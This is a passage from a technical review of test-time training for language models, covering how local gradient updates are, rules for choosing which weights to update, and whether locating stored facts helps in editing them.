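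An ordinary gradient step is only partly local, which is often not enough. According to Mitchell and colleagues, fine-tuning on a single example tends to overfit and to change unrelated answers, even with a limit on how far the weights may move. Their method trains small networks to adjust u and δ before the update. The training penalises changes in the model's output probabilities on randomly chosen unrelated inputs, so it needs a supply of such inputs in advance. A mask that blocks whole columns of W is a crude form of the same adjustment, since it sets some entries of u to zero.

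The formula is harder to apply to language models because they generate answers one token at a time. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies Ren's version directly only to the first token of a response. After that, a small shift in one token's probability can change the rest of the answer. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) extends the analysis to whole responses and tracks how influence accumulates among the different answers a model could give.

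### Where the approximation fails

The formula treats each output as a straight-line function of the weights. This is exact for a single linear layer at any step size, but only approximate in deeper networks, where weights multiply one another. Suppose the output is a·b·x, with a = b = x = 1 and a target of 2. The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is −1, so a step of size η raises both weights to 1 + η. The formula predicts that the output rises by 2η, while the true rise is 2η + η². At η = 0.01 the predicted rise is 0.02 and the true rise is 0.0201, but at η = 0.5 they are 1 and 1.25. Ren's derivation has an error of the same order, η², provided the gradients stay bounded.

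ReLU units can produce a worse error. If a unit's weighted sum on the bread recipe is −0.1, its slope is zero, so it contributes nothing to the predicted interference. But a large step on the court opinion might raise that sum to 0.15, which switches the unit on and changes the network's output on the recipe.

In real networks, the kernel changes over many steps. Jacot and colleagues prove that it stays constant throughout training only in the limit of infinitely wide layers. If a system computes the gradients for a batch of tokens at the same weights, as Sun and colleagues do for 16 tokens at a time, the batch counts as one step and the formula applies to their combined update. The kernel then has to be recomputed for the next batch.

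Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, give two conditions for using a single kernel throughout fine-tuning. Each step's effect must match the straight-line approximation, and the gradients of the outputs must stay close to their values before fine-tuning. In experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often met these conditions when a meaningful prompt turned the task into filling in a blank. The models had already trained on filling in blanks, so in theory they start with small errors and their weights need to move only a little. The lawyer's model had likewise already trained on predicting the next word, which is its task on the opinion, and this suggests that a few small steps would also meet the conditions. This is less certain for passages full of unfamiliar names, which produce most of the update.

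Rahimi Afzal and colleagues keep training in the straight-line regime by pulling the weights back towards their starting values, much as Krause and colleagues did in dynamic evaluation. Under squared loss, with a pull of strength λ, their bound on drift after training time t grows like (1 − e^(−λt))/λ instead of t. For λ = 0.1, this factor is 6.3 at t = 10 and levels off at 10, compared with 10 at t = 10 and 100 at t = 100 without the pull. Their bound on the gap between the real model and its straight-line version keeps growing even with the pull. Too strong a pull also hurts performance on the new task.

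Ren makes a weaker assumption, that the ranking of which inputs affect each other most stays roughly stable. In his digit experiment, the kernel was erratic for about the first 30 passes through the data. After that, its size still changed a lot, but the ranking stayed mostly the same. A stable ranking might be enough for choosing a mask, since the designer mainly needs to know which inputs are most at risk.

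The effect of a step also depends on the optimiser. Engineers often train language models with Adam, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. Malladi and colleagues explain that, early in training, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, and the gradient's sign determines only whether the weight goes up or down. They therefore adjust the kernel to use the signs of the training input's gradients. They also cite a finding by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam's later stages when batches are large. A system that starts a fresh optimiser for each input is always in the early stage.

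Adam largely undoes the locality of the gradient. If the input in the worked example becomes (1, 0.01, 1), with a faint signal in the second position, an ordinary step of 0.25 moves the second weight of the first row by only 0.0025, so the first output on (0, 1, 0) hardly changes. The second output is now wrong by 0.01, which moves each of its weights by at most 0.0025. Adam's first step, with the same step size, moves all six weights by 0.25 in the direction of their slopes, and the outputs on (0, 1, 0) go from (0, 1) to (0.25, 0.75). Weights with a slope of exactly zero don't move on the first step, but a network with smoothed units has few of those.

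Momentum and weight decay, two other additions that Hübotter and Krause describe, can change a weight even when its current gradient is zero. Momentum carries over part of each step into the next. If it carries over 90%, a weight that moved by 0.25 on the court opinion will move by another 0.225 on the bread recipe, even if its gradient on the recipe is zero. Weight decay shrinks the weights at every step, whatever the input. To keep a weight fixed, the system therefore has to mask the final weight change, not just the gradient.

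## Rules for choosing which weights to update

An update mask fully fits this design only if the system computes it anew for each input. Masks that a designer fixes in advance are simpler, though, so a more elaborate rule is worth using only if it performs better. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), which sorts methods by what they update, finds no universal advantage in updating more weights.

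### Subsets fixed in advance

The smallest set of weights commonly updated is the scale and shift in each normalisation layer, which Tent trains. According to *Private and Stable Test-Time Adaptation with Differential Privacy* (2026), updating only these weights helps prevent overfitting and keep the updates stable. Changing them can strengthen or weaken features that the network already computes. That may be enough to adapt to a foggy photograph, but these weights have little capacity to store the names and definitions in a contract.

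Another small set of parameters to update is the biases, the constants that units add to their weighted sums. The gradient of an ordinary weight is the unit's error times an input, so the weight doesn't change when that input is zero. A bias's gradient is the error alone, and changing a bias shifts the unit's sum by the same amount on every input. Even so, the damage to performance on the original kind of data can be small. When Behera and colleagues updated only the biases of their speech network, the quality score rose from 2.981 to 3.088. They then froze the updated networks and tested them on speech like that in the original training data, where the score had been 3.126 before any updates. It fell to 3.065 after the wider update and to 3.093 after the bias update. Updating only the biases therefore gave about two-thirds of the wider update's benefit with slightly more than half the damage,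 which is only a modestly better trade-off.

An adapter can hold more information, and an engineer can detach it afterwards. But Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* that an adapter's low-rank change applies to every token the model processes.

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, update part of the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately between the attention layers. Each block expands a token's representation with two matrices and compresses it again with a third, W. Feng and colleagues freeze the first two and update W after every chunk of text:

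W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ

Each row of Z holds one token's input to W, and the matching row of V̂ holds its target, built from the embeddings (numerical codes) of the tokens that follow. The loss is minus the dot product of output and target, so its gradient doesn't depend on W. Each chunk therefore adds its input-target pairs to W regardless of what W already holds, much as linear attention does. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

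They prove that when a word recurs in the text, the update raises the score of the word that followed it earlier and hardly changes the other scores. However, the proof assumes that unrelated tokens contribute nothing on average, which excludes most of the interference. The model also needs some further training before use. They report that, after this training, a model with 4 billion weights gets better results on texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

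*Learning Prostate Anatomy at Test Time for Cancer Detection in Micro-Ultrasound* (2026) updates the first few Transformer blocks of an image network, using an outline of the prostate from a separate frozen network as the target. The system resets these blocks after every image but keeps the optimiser's state, so if the optimiser uses momentum, one patient's image can affect the update for the next patient's image.

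*Surgical Fine-Tuning* (Lee et al., 2022) found that the best layers to train depend on how the new data differ from the training data. A designer who picks the layers in advance is therefore assuming a particular kind of difference, and no single depth is likely to suit every case.

### Large gradients and active units

One way to let the input decide is to keep the weights with the largest gradients. If gᵢ is the gradient of weight i, a masked step lowers the loss on the current input, to first order, by

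η Σᵢ mᵢ gᵢ²

For a fixed number of weights, updating those with the largest gradients therefore gives the largest drop. The rule still needs a full backward pass. A more serious problem is that it doesn't take other inputs into account. Since gradients grow with a unit's activity, a unit strongly active on nearly all English text will tend to produce large gradients on the court opinion too.

Fisher information measures how much the model's other predictions depend on a weight. In its simplest form, Fᵢ is the squared gradient of the model's log-probability with respect to weight i, averaged over many background examples. Elastic weight consolidation, a 2017 method, uses Fisher information to hold important weights near their old values. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method with elastic weight consolidation.

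Fisher information could also help to choose a mask. Suppose that changing each weight by δᵢ does about ½ Σ Fᵢδᵢ² of damage on background text, where Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher value. If gᵢ is the gradient of the current loss, the least damaging way to lower that loss by a given amount is to move each weight in proportion to gᵢ/Fᵢ. Each weight's contribution to the reduction is then proportional to gᵢ²/Fᵢ, which can serve as its score. A weight with a gradient of 4 and a Fisher value of 16 scores 1, while a weight with a gradient of 1 and a Fisher value of 0.01 scores 100. The plain gradient rule would rank the first weight higher. The system has to store an extra number for every weight, which for Llama 7B means another 14 gigabytes at the same precision. The score also ignores interactions between weights.

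A weight can be relevant even if its gradient is small. Many language models use SiLU, a smoothed version of ReLU whose slope is 0.5 at zero but about −0.0004 at −10. A unit whose weighted sum is far below zero therefore receives almost no update. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) exploits this. It finds the units that would help a model learn a forbidden skill and pushes them into the flat region, so that later training changes them less. A rule that selects the weights with the largest gradients would skip those units.

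Keeping the most active units takes less compute, since the forward pass has already computed every activation. It also favors units that are highly active on every input.

The largest gradients may also come from passages that have nothing to do with the lawyer's question. *A Decision-Theoretic View of Test-Time Training* (2026) derives a rule that accounts for the question. If the weights may move in only k directions, the best choice is the k leading eigenvectors of a matrix that depends on the query. For a Transformer, the rule becomes a score for each attention block or head. In the experiments, each prompt contained ten worked examples, and the query was a new digit. The system updated only the attention weights that determine what information one token passes to another. Choosing heads by their relevance to the query worked better than choosing those that best fitted the prompt. This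 mask does depend on the input, but the tasks are tiny compared with a 150-page opinion, and the lawyer's prompt contains no worked answers.

### Experts chosen by a router

Some networks already select weights for each input. In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward block consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Experts that receive no tokens have a gradient of zero. Freezing all weights outside the experts therefore limits the update to the experts the router chose, without extra computation to select them.

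This mask is very coarse for a whole document. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each token to two. If it chose at random, the chance that a given expert received none of 100 tokens would be (62/64)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, so a single paragraph would use all but two or three experts. Real routers don't choose at random, but engineers often train them to spread tokens evenly across experts, which tends to widen the mask.

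*Routing in Gradient Space: Balanced Usage Is Not Expert Specialization* (2026) trains the router to group inputs whose gradients are compatible, meaning that a step on one input also helps with the other. This raised accuracy on text classification. Updates to experts trained this way should spill over mostly to inputs that benefit from them. However, the method shapes the router during training, and the experiments don't include updates at test time.

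### Memory slots specific to the input

Lin and colleagues select among much smaller units. In a 22-layer model with 1.3 billion weights, they replace the feed-forward block in layer 12 with a memory layer of one million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both made of ordinary trainable weights. The layer turns a token into a query, finds the 32 keys that best match the query, and outputs a weighted average of their values. It runs four such lookups in parallel.

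Updating every slot that a text reads still caused heavy forgetting, since some slots help with grammar and other general work. The researchers therefore borrowed a formula from document search called TF-IDF, which picks out words that are common in one document and rare elsewhere. For slot i, the score is

s(i) = [c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)] · log[(N + 1) / (n(i) + 1)]

where c(i) is how often the current batch reads the slot, N is the number of background batches and n(i) is how many of those read the slot at least once. The main experiments used 1,000 background batches of ordinary pretraining text.

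Suppose the model reads slots 1,000 times while processing the court opinion. It reads a grammar slot 50 times, but it also reads that slot in 900 of the 1,000 background batches, so the slot scores 0.05 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.005. It reads another slot only 10 times, but that slot is used in just four background batches, so it scores 0.01 × log(1,001/5), or about 0.053, ten times as much. The model uses all the slots to compute its output, then updates only the values of the t highest-scoring slots. The keys and the rest of the network stay frozen. The background counts don't change during training, so the system can store them with the model.

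To test the method on small amounts of data, Lin and colleagues rewrote 1,000 trivia questions as statements and taught them to the model in sequence. Each batch contained paraphrases of a single statement, and each step updated 500 slots. They then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of questions, and measured F1, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. For the same amount of new knowledge, F1 fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with a LoRA adapter, and 11% with sparse memory updates.

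A second test used 1,824 passages from the Wikipedia pages behind 100 questions. The model trained on several synthetic versions of one passage at a time and updated 10,000 slots per step. Full fine-tuning and LoRA could match the memory model on the 100 questions but caused much more forgetting.

The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the memory model knew more at the start and the methods used different optimisers. Lin and colleagues picked the best optimiser for each method, which was plain gradient descent for the memory slots and AdamW, a variant of Adam, for the others. The optimiser doesn't seem to explain the gap, though. The memory model still forgot less when every method used AdamW. With plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning reached an F1 of at most 0.65 on the new facts, compared with more than 0.7 for the memory slots, and its NaturalQuestions score at that point was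 0.01, down from 0.14 at the gentlest settings.

Lin and colleagues also tested a version of the most-active rule that ranks slots by raw read counts. With 500 slots, the model learned the facts about as well as when the ranking used background counts, but it forgot more. With only 50 slots, the gap widened for both learning and forgetting. The model also forgot more when the background counts came from the trivia questions themselves, because the rule no longer protected slots that other kinds of text use.

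A learned fact is useful only if the model reads some of the updated slots when it later answers a question about that fact. To see how many slots a fact involves, the researchers counted those the model read for every paraphrase of the fact and also for the question. This shared set typically contained 100 to 500 slots, out of the 1,000 to 100,000 that the model reads for a batch. A fact about a cat called Vienna in the sitcom *Rising Damp* had 169 shared slots, but updating 25 was enough for a correct answer. In the examples they examined, the highest-scoring slots generally matched the shared ones, even though the rule did not use the question.

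Of all these rules, this one comes closest to the full design, because the text determines the mask and no reward enters the update. It does need a network with a memory layer, which few finished models have. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to a finished Qwen model with half a billion weights. They put 16,384 slots at each of three depths, trained the new layers on general conversations, and then trained on 60,000 medical exam questions, updating 512 slots per layer in each step. They compared TF-IDF with a second score,

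s(i) = p(i) · log[p(i) / q(i)]

where p(i) is the slot's share of reads in the current batch and q(i) its share in background text. This is the slot's contribution to the KL divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ.

| Method | Weights updated per step | Medical accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Trivia accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
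| Memory slots, TF-IDF | 1.38 million | 34.6% | 12.77 | 25.5% |
| Memory slots, KL | 1.38 million | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 9 million | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | 494 million | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

These results are less favorable than the original ones. The methods that forgot least also learned least, so weaker updates may explain part of the protection. With TF-IDF, the model learned almost nothing until the researchers also let it adjust the strength of each memory layer, which raised its accuracy to 36.9%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effect of sparse updates from that of the preliminary training. Replacing the original feed-forward blocks with memory, instead of adding memory beside them, raised perplexity by about 26%. Neither TF-IDF nor KL is clearly better. In earlier experiments by Goyal and colleagues, TF-IDF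 led to less forgetting on one set of questions and KL did better on another.

### Merging experts trained in advance

Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025), in *Local Mixtures of Experts*, do all the training beforehand and leave only the selection for test time. They divide a training corpus into clusters of similar texts and train one adapter on each. For cluster k they also store φₖ, the average embedding of its texts, rescaled to length 1. When a prompt with embedding φ* arrives, the system computes

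pₖ = softmax(φₖ · φ* / β)

wₖ = max(0, pₖ − τ) / Σⱼ max(0, pⱼ − τ)

and combines the adapters with weights wₖ. Softmax turns the similarities into positive shares that add up to one. A smaller β concentrates the shares on the closest clusters, and τ removes clusters that barely matter. If three shares are 0.6, 0.395 and 0.005 and τ is 0.01, the third adapter drops out and the other two get weights of about 0.605 and 0.395.

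With Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, selecting, loading and merging ten adapters takes about 115 milliseconds, roughly as long as generating 20 tokens. Running 100 gradient steps at test time would take about 15 seconds. But each adapter takes up about 172 megabytes of storage, so 1,000 of them need about 172 gigabytes.

On Wikipedia text, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity from 8.674 to 7.849. Merging ten of 100 adapters lowered it to 7.510, slightly better than the 7.559 from training at test time. On Python code, training at test time gave a lower perplexity than merging (2.441 against 2.492). Merging helped much less on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the best merged model scored 48.96% and the fine-tuned one 48.10%. Increasing the number of adapters to 1,000 did not lower perplexity further.

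A cluster's average embedding can be close to the prompt even when none of its texts are. Bertolissi and colleagues give the example of three texts with embeddings −1, 0 and 1 and a prompt at 0. A cluster containing −1 and 1 has an average of 0, so the rule selects it over a cluster that contains the text at 0.

A more basic limitation for the lawyer is that merging uses the opinion to choose which adapters to combine, but never takes a gradient step on it. The model could get better at reading appeal court prose without learning anything this court decided.

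### Choosing the data instead of the weights

The 15-second method in that comparison is nearest-neighbour training, which Moritz Hardt and Yu Sun proposed in 2024. It resembles Bottou and Vapnik's local learning, but it fine-tunes an already trained language model on the texts whose embeddings are closest to the prompt's. Bertolissi and colleagues' version takes one gradient step on each of 100 texts, starting with the most similar. The gradients on these texts determine how far each weight moves.

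The closest texts may be nearly identical. If 100 news sites carried the same report about the court, the model would take 100 steps on the same few facts. SIFT, a 2025 method from Hübotter and colleagues, addresses this by choosing examples that together reduce the model's uncertainty about its answer, so a near-copy of an earlier choice adds little. The 100 closest texts can also leave out relevant ones, which Bertolissi and colleagues suggest is why merging did better on Wikipedia.

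Some evidence suggests that good data matters more than a stronger update. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) found that, for a model that matches images with text, larger learning rates and more steps brought limited, diminishing gains, while the amount and quality of the test-time data largely determined the improvement. But selecting data doesn't confine the update to relevant weights, and the loss comes from retrieved texts, not from the input alone.

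### Preparing a place for later updates

In an ordinary network, nobody decides where training stores each kind of knowledge. Causal tracing and parameter decomposition try to find it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control it during training. For each training example, the engineer supplies a mask that determines which part of the network may learn from it. In the simplest version, a layer's output a becomes

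m ⊙ a + (1 − m) ⊙ stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a but passes no gradient back. The output is unchanged, but only the entries where m is 1 carry a learning signal to earlier weights.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and, in 13 of its 20 layers, restricted the learning signal from the word "California" to one dimension of the internal representation. After training, that dimension was also closely aligned with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they hadn't routed there. They call this absorption. Once a region has useful features for a topic, the network uses them for related examples too, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. Absorption matters for test-time learning because engineers can't label every future input, such as each new court opinion.

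They also routed 20 words related to virology into a small region of a model with 700 million weights. Deleting the region at first raised the loss more on general text (by 1.94) than on virology text (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with a little general training and retrained it on two virology examples, which left the loss 0.18 above its original value on virology text and 0.03 above it on general text.

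The most relevant result for test-time learning is from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). The paper trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, using masks to reserve one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward units in each block for Spanish. When the trained model was given new text without masks, Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish weights and English text mostly updated the others, as measured by gradients relative to the size of the weights. A network trained this way might therefore confine later updates mostly to the relevant weights without a rule for selecting them.

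The separation was much weaker outside the reserved region, where the two languages produced gradients of similar size. Shilov and colleagues point out that the direction of an update probably matters as well as its size. Their leakage results are more encouraging. In one run, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens not labelled as Spanish, and the rest of the network learned only about as much from them as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens. In a similar experiment with biology articles, the method slowed training on general knowledge by about 6%. The largest model had only 254 million weights, and two languages are easier to tell apart than closely related subjects such as contract law and tort law.

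*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the approach to models with up to 5 billion weights. The method adds a small module for each labelled domain, and the label on the training data determines which module learns. In a test on children's stories, the network did as well on topics with an active module as an ordinary model does after 95% of its training. For models trained separately on each topic, the equivalent figure was 96%. The isolation is deliberately incomplete. In the main experiment, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, about half of the specialised batches also updated the shared weights.

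Other researchers have used gradient masks for related purposes. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) confines memorised sequences to separate weights, and *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts while the attention layers stay frozen.

All of this work mainly aims to isolate knowledge so that engineers can remove it or switch it off. To use it for the lawyer, engineers would have to reserve a region for law before training, and later opinions would still interfere with one another inside that region.

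The table lists the rules, starting with the three fixed subsets.

| Rule | What goes in | Selection step | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation weights or biases | Nothing from the input | Designer picks them once | Very low | Little room for new facts |
| Adapter | Nothing from the input | Designer picks its size and position | A small set of added weights | Affects every input |
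| Feed-forward projection | Nothing from the input | Designer picks the matrix | Some further training before use | All stored pairs share one matrix |
| Largest gradients | Loss on the input | Keep the largest | Full backward pass and a sort | Favours weights that most inputs use |
| Gradients and Fisher information | Loss on the input, background text | Keep the highest gᵢ²/Fᵢ | One more stored number per weight | Treats weights as independent |
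| Most active units | Activations on the input | Keep the most active | Almost none | Favours general-purpose units |
| Query-related attention heads | Prompt and query | Keep the highest-scoring heads | A score for every head | Tested on small digit tasks |
| Mixture-of-experts router | Each token | Router picks a few experts | None beyond normal use | A long text reaches most experts |
| Specific memory slots | Read counts for the batch and background text | Keep the top t slots | A memory layer and stored counts | Protects only what the background covers |
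| Merged experts | Prompt embedding | Weight the closest clusters | About 0.1 seconds, plus storage | Learns nothing from the input itself |
| Nearest neighbours or SIFT | Prompt embedding and a corpus | Pick training texts, not weights | About 15 seconds for 100 steps | Doesn't confine the update |
| Gradient routing | Topic labels during training | Assign each topic a region | Special training, about 6% slower in one test | Needs the topics in advance |

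## Why "relevant to this input" is hard to define

A part of a network might count as relevant to the court opinion because it is active when the model reads the opinion, because small changes to it would greatly change the loss, or because removing it changes the output. But the lawyer wants a part that the system can change so that the model learns the opinion and still answers other questions as before. Even in a small network, these four definitions can each select a different part.

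Suppose four hidden units each feed one of two outputs through a single weight. On the opinion, the first output is 2 and should be 3, while the second is correctly 0.5. Units A, B and C are as active on the bread recipe as on the opinion, and D is active only on texts that name the respondent. The loss is half the squared error, so a weight's gradient is again the output's error times the unit's activity. The last column shows how far the first output moves on the recipe if the system corrects the error on the opinion by changing only that unit's weight.

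| Unit | Feeds | Weight | Activity | Size of gradient | Change if removed | Shift on the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | second output | 0.1 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | cannot correct the error |
| B | first output | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| C | first output | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| D | first output | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Unit A is the most active, the weight from B has the largest gradient, and removing C changes an output the most. But only D can correct the error without disturbing the recipe, and D ranks at or near the bottom on those three measures. Removing a part shows whether the model uses it now, which is weak evidence about where to store something new.

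The fourth definition is also the hardest to apply. The interference formula estimates the shift on any other input, but the definition requires knowing which inputs will come up and which of their answers should change.

### Parts with a backup

Suppose an output is the larger of two units' values, and both units are 1 on a given input. Removing either unit leaves the output at 1, so both seem irrelevant when tested separately, although removing both lowers the output to 0. Gradients can also mislead. If the second unit is at 0.99 instead, only the first has a nonzero gradient, yet removing the first lowers the output by only 0.01.

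Which units matter also depends on the correction. The system can raise the output to 2 by changing only one unit, but it has to change both to lower the output to 0. A mask that contains only one would leave the output at about 1. Testing groups of parts would reveal such pairs, but 20 parts form over a million groups.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found backups in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 prompts that test factual knowledge, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's importance to the score of the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score while all other layers stay fixed. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts and letting the later layers respond. On most prompts and in most layers, the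 replacement lowered the score by less than the direct effect, although they had expected it to lower the score by at least that much because it could also disrupt later layers.

Later layers were compensating. When the researchers removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. Some late feed-forward blocks that normally lower the top answer's score also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. A layer that directly adds 10 points would therefore appear to add only about 3 in a removal test.

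An earlier study attributed a similar effect in GPT-2 to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off. McGrath and colleagues ruled that out for their model, which was trained without dropout. They conjecture that gradient descent sometimes breaks parts of a network during training, which would make backups useful. Their experiments replaced whole layers, so they don't show how individual weights behave. Later papers on the subject include *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026).

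McGrath and colleagues conclude that a network is more likely to withstand the removal of its more important components. A mask that selects parts by the effect of removing them could therefore miss the parts that contribute most. They also ask which part is responsible for an answer when one layer produces it but another would do so if the first were removed. If an opinion in the input contradicts something the model learned earlier, an update might have to change both layers.

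### One function, different gradients

A ReLU unit with incoming weight w and outgoing weight v adds v · max(0, wx) to the output. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output the same for every input but changes the gradients. With x = 1, w = 1, v = 2 and a target of 3, the output is 2, and the gradients of half the squared error are −2 for w and −1 for v. A rule that selects the weight with the largest gradient in magnitude therefore selects w. After the rescaling, w is 10 and v is 0.2, so the gradients are −0.2 and −10, and the same rule selects v.

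At a learning rate of 0.01, the masked step also raises the output by different amounts, from 2 to 2.04 in the first network and from 2 to 3 in the second. The two networks gave identical answers before the step, so the opinion doesn't explain the difference.

Attention layers can be rescaled in the same way. Multiplying the query weights by 10 and dividing the key weights by 10 leaves their dot products unchanged. In an adapter, multiplying A by 10 and dividing B by 10 leaves the product BA unchanged.

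One remedy is to score each weight by its gradient times its value, which gives −2 for both weights in both networks. But a weight of zero always scores zero, so this rule would never choose the weight from unit D. Dividing the squared gradient by the weight's Fisher information, gᵢ²/Fᵢ, works better here because rescaling changes both quantities by the same factor, and a weight of zero can still get a high score.

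### Weights with several jobs

Superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, causes a problem that no measurement on the opinion alone can detect. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied small artificial networks that did this when each concept was rare. For example, two units can represent three concepts if their directions are evenly spaced around a circle: (1, 0) for the respondent's name, (−0.5, 0.87) for sourdough and (−0.5, −0.87) for French verbs.

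Suppose two weights connect these two units to an output. Raising the first weight by 0.3 raises the output for the respondent by 0.3 and lowers it for sourdough and French verbs by 0.15 each. No change to the two weights can affect the respondent alone, because the three directions add up to zero and so the three shifts must too. Later layers might suppress the unwanted shifts, but the shifts can't be detected from the opinion because it never mentions sourdough.

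The first three definitions also tend to rate general machinery, such as grammar, as relevant to any text. The background counts that Lin and colleagues use for memory slots correct for this, but relevance then depends on the choice of background. For an appeal court opinion, a background of recipes makes all the legal vocabulary distinctive, while a background of other appeal court opinions leaves only the case's names, facts and holding.

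A concept that the model has not yet learned is not stored anywhere in the network. Suppose the input is a court opinion that sets a new test for when a contractor's silence counts as consent. Removing parts of the network cannot reveal where the test is stored, and the network's activity shows only the older concepts it uses to process the text. The gradient shows where a change would lower the loss, but usually many different changes would. Someone therefore has to choose where to store the test, as engineers do when they use gradient routing to reserve a region of the network.

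### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Single facts offer a simpler test of whether finding a part helps with changing it. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced an editing method called ROME and chose where to apply it with causal tracing. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate the tracing with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The intact model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. A second run adds random noise to the numerical codes for "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. A third run keeps the noise but restores the outputs of a few neighbouring layers, at one token, to their values from the first run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

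effect = [p(restored) − p(noisy)] / [p(intact) − p(noisy)]

If the third run gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.5, the effect is 0.499/0.922, or about 0.54.

On average across many facts, tracing pointed to feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME edits one of these blocks. It treats a weight matrix as a store of keys and values, as the key-value layers of Sun and Li's group do, and makes a rank-one change to the matrix so that the subject leads to a new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights and 28 layers, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

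Hase and colleagues tested whether edits work better at the layers where tracing locates the fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false answer, repeating the edit at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that it achieved. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in the scores, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

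One weakness of the comparison is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer with a limit on how far weights may move, where the layer explained 75.6% of the variation and tracing added only 0.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues also tried strengthening facts and erasing them, a second model, a second set of questions, and another way of locating facts. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation in this score. The result also held for the 74 facts that tracing placed in just a few layers.

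Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers and happens to be stored in some of them. Each layer adds to a running total, so an edit in one layer may override what others contribute. Tracing finds where information passes during a run, while an edit has to be made where it can outweigh that information. They add that tracing was still useful, since ROME works better on average at the subject's last token. Their prompts were short English sentences about simple facts, so they do not claim that the result holds for other kinds of knowledge or for larger models.

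Later tests had mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts and located it at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the wording. Three prompts are only an illustration, but they show how a mask could select different layers if the lawyer rephrased the question. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, tracing strength and editing success had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream. In both models, two other methods of locating facts agreed closely with tracing, so measurement error probably doesn't explain the gap. The 0.98 correlation doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares layers, while their main test compared individual facts.

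Finer localisation might work better. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports more successful edits with fewer side effects than methods that rely on causal tracing, though with some loss of fluency.

A successful edit is poor evidence that the location was right. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit to a model's internal representations at a given location. They found that such edits at randomly chosen locations could work as well as retraining the full model for the desired behaviour. This makes the relevant part harder to identify, but it also means that an update may succeed in many places, and the choice among them then depends on side effects.

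### Facts that should change together

Changing one fact can damage others about the same subject. Hase and colleagues cite an example from Meng and colleagues in which, after an edit to an island's location, the model starts to treat the island as a university campus. They call this essence drift.

Hase and colleagues measured this drift by having the unedited model write five short continuations of "[subject] is a", which tend to describe the subject's main properties, and checking how much the edit raised the model's perplexity on those texts. Edits to later layers generally caused less drift. Earlier layers mostly did better on the other scores, which covered the edit itself, paraphrases of the prompt, and similar subjects, such as Marseille after an edit about Paris. The best layer therefore depends partly on which side effects the evaluator counts.

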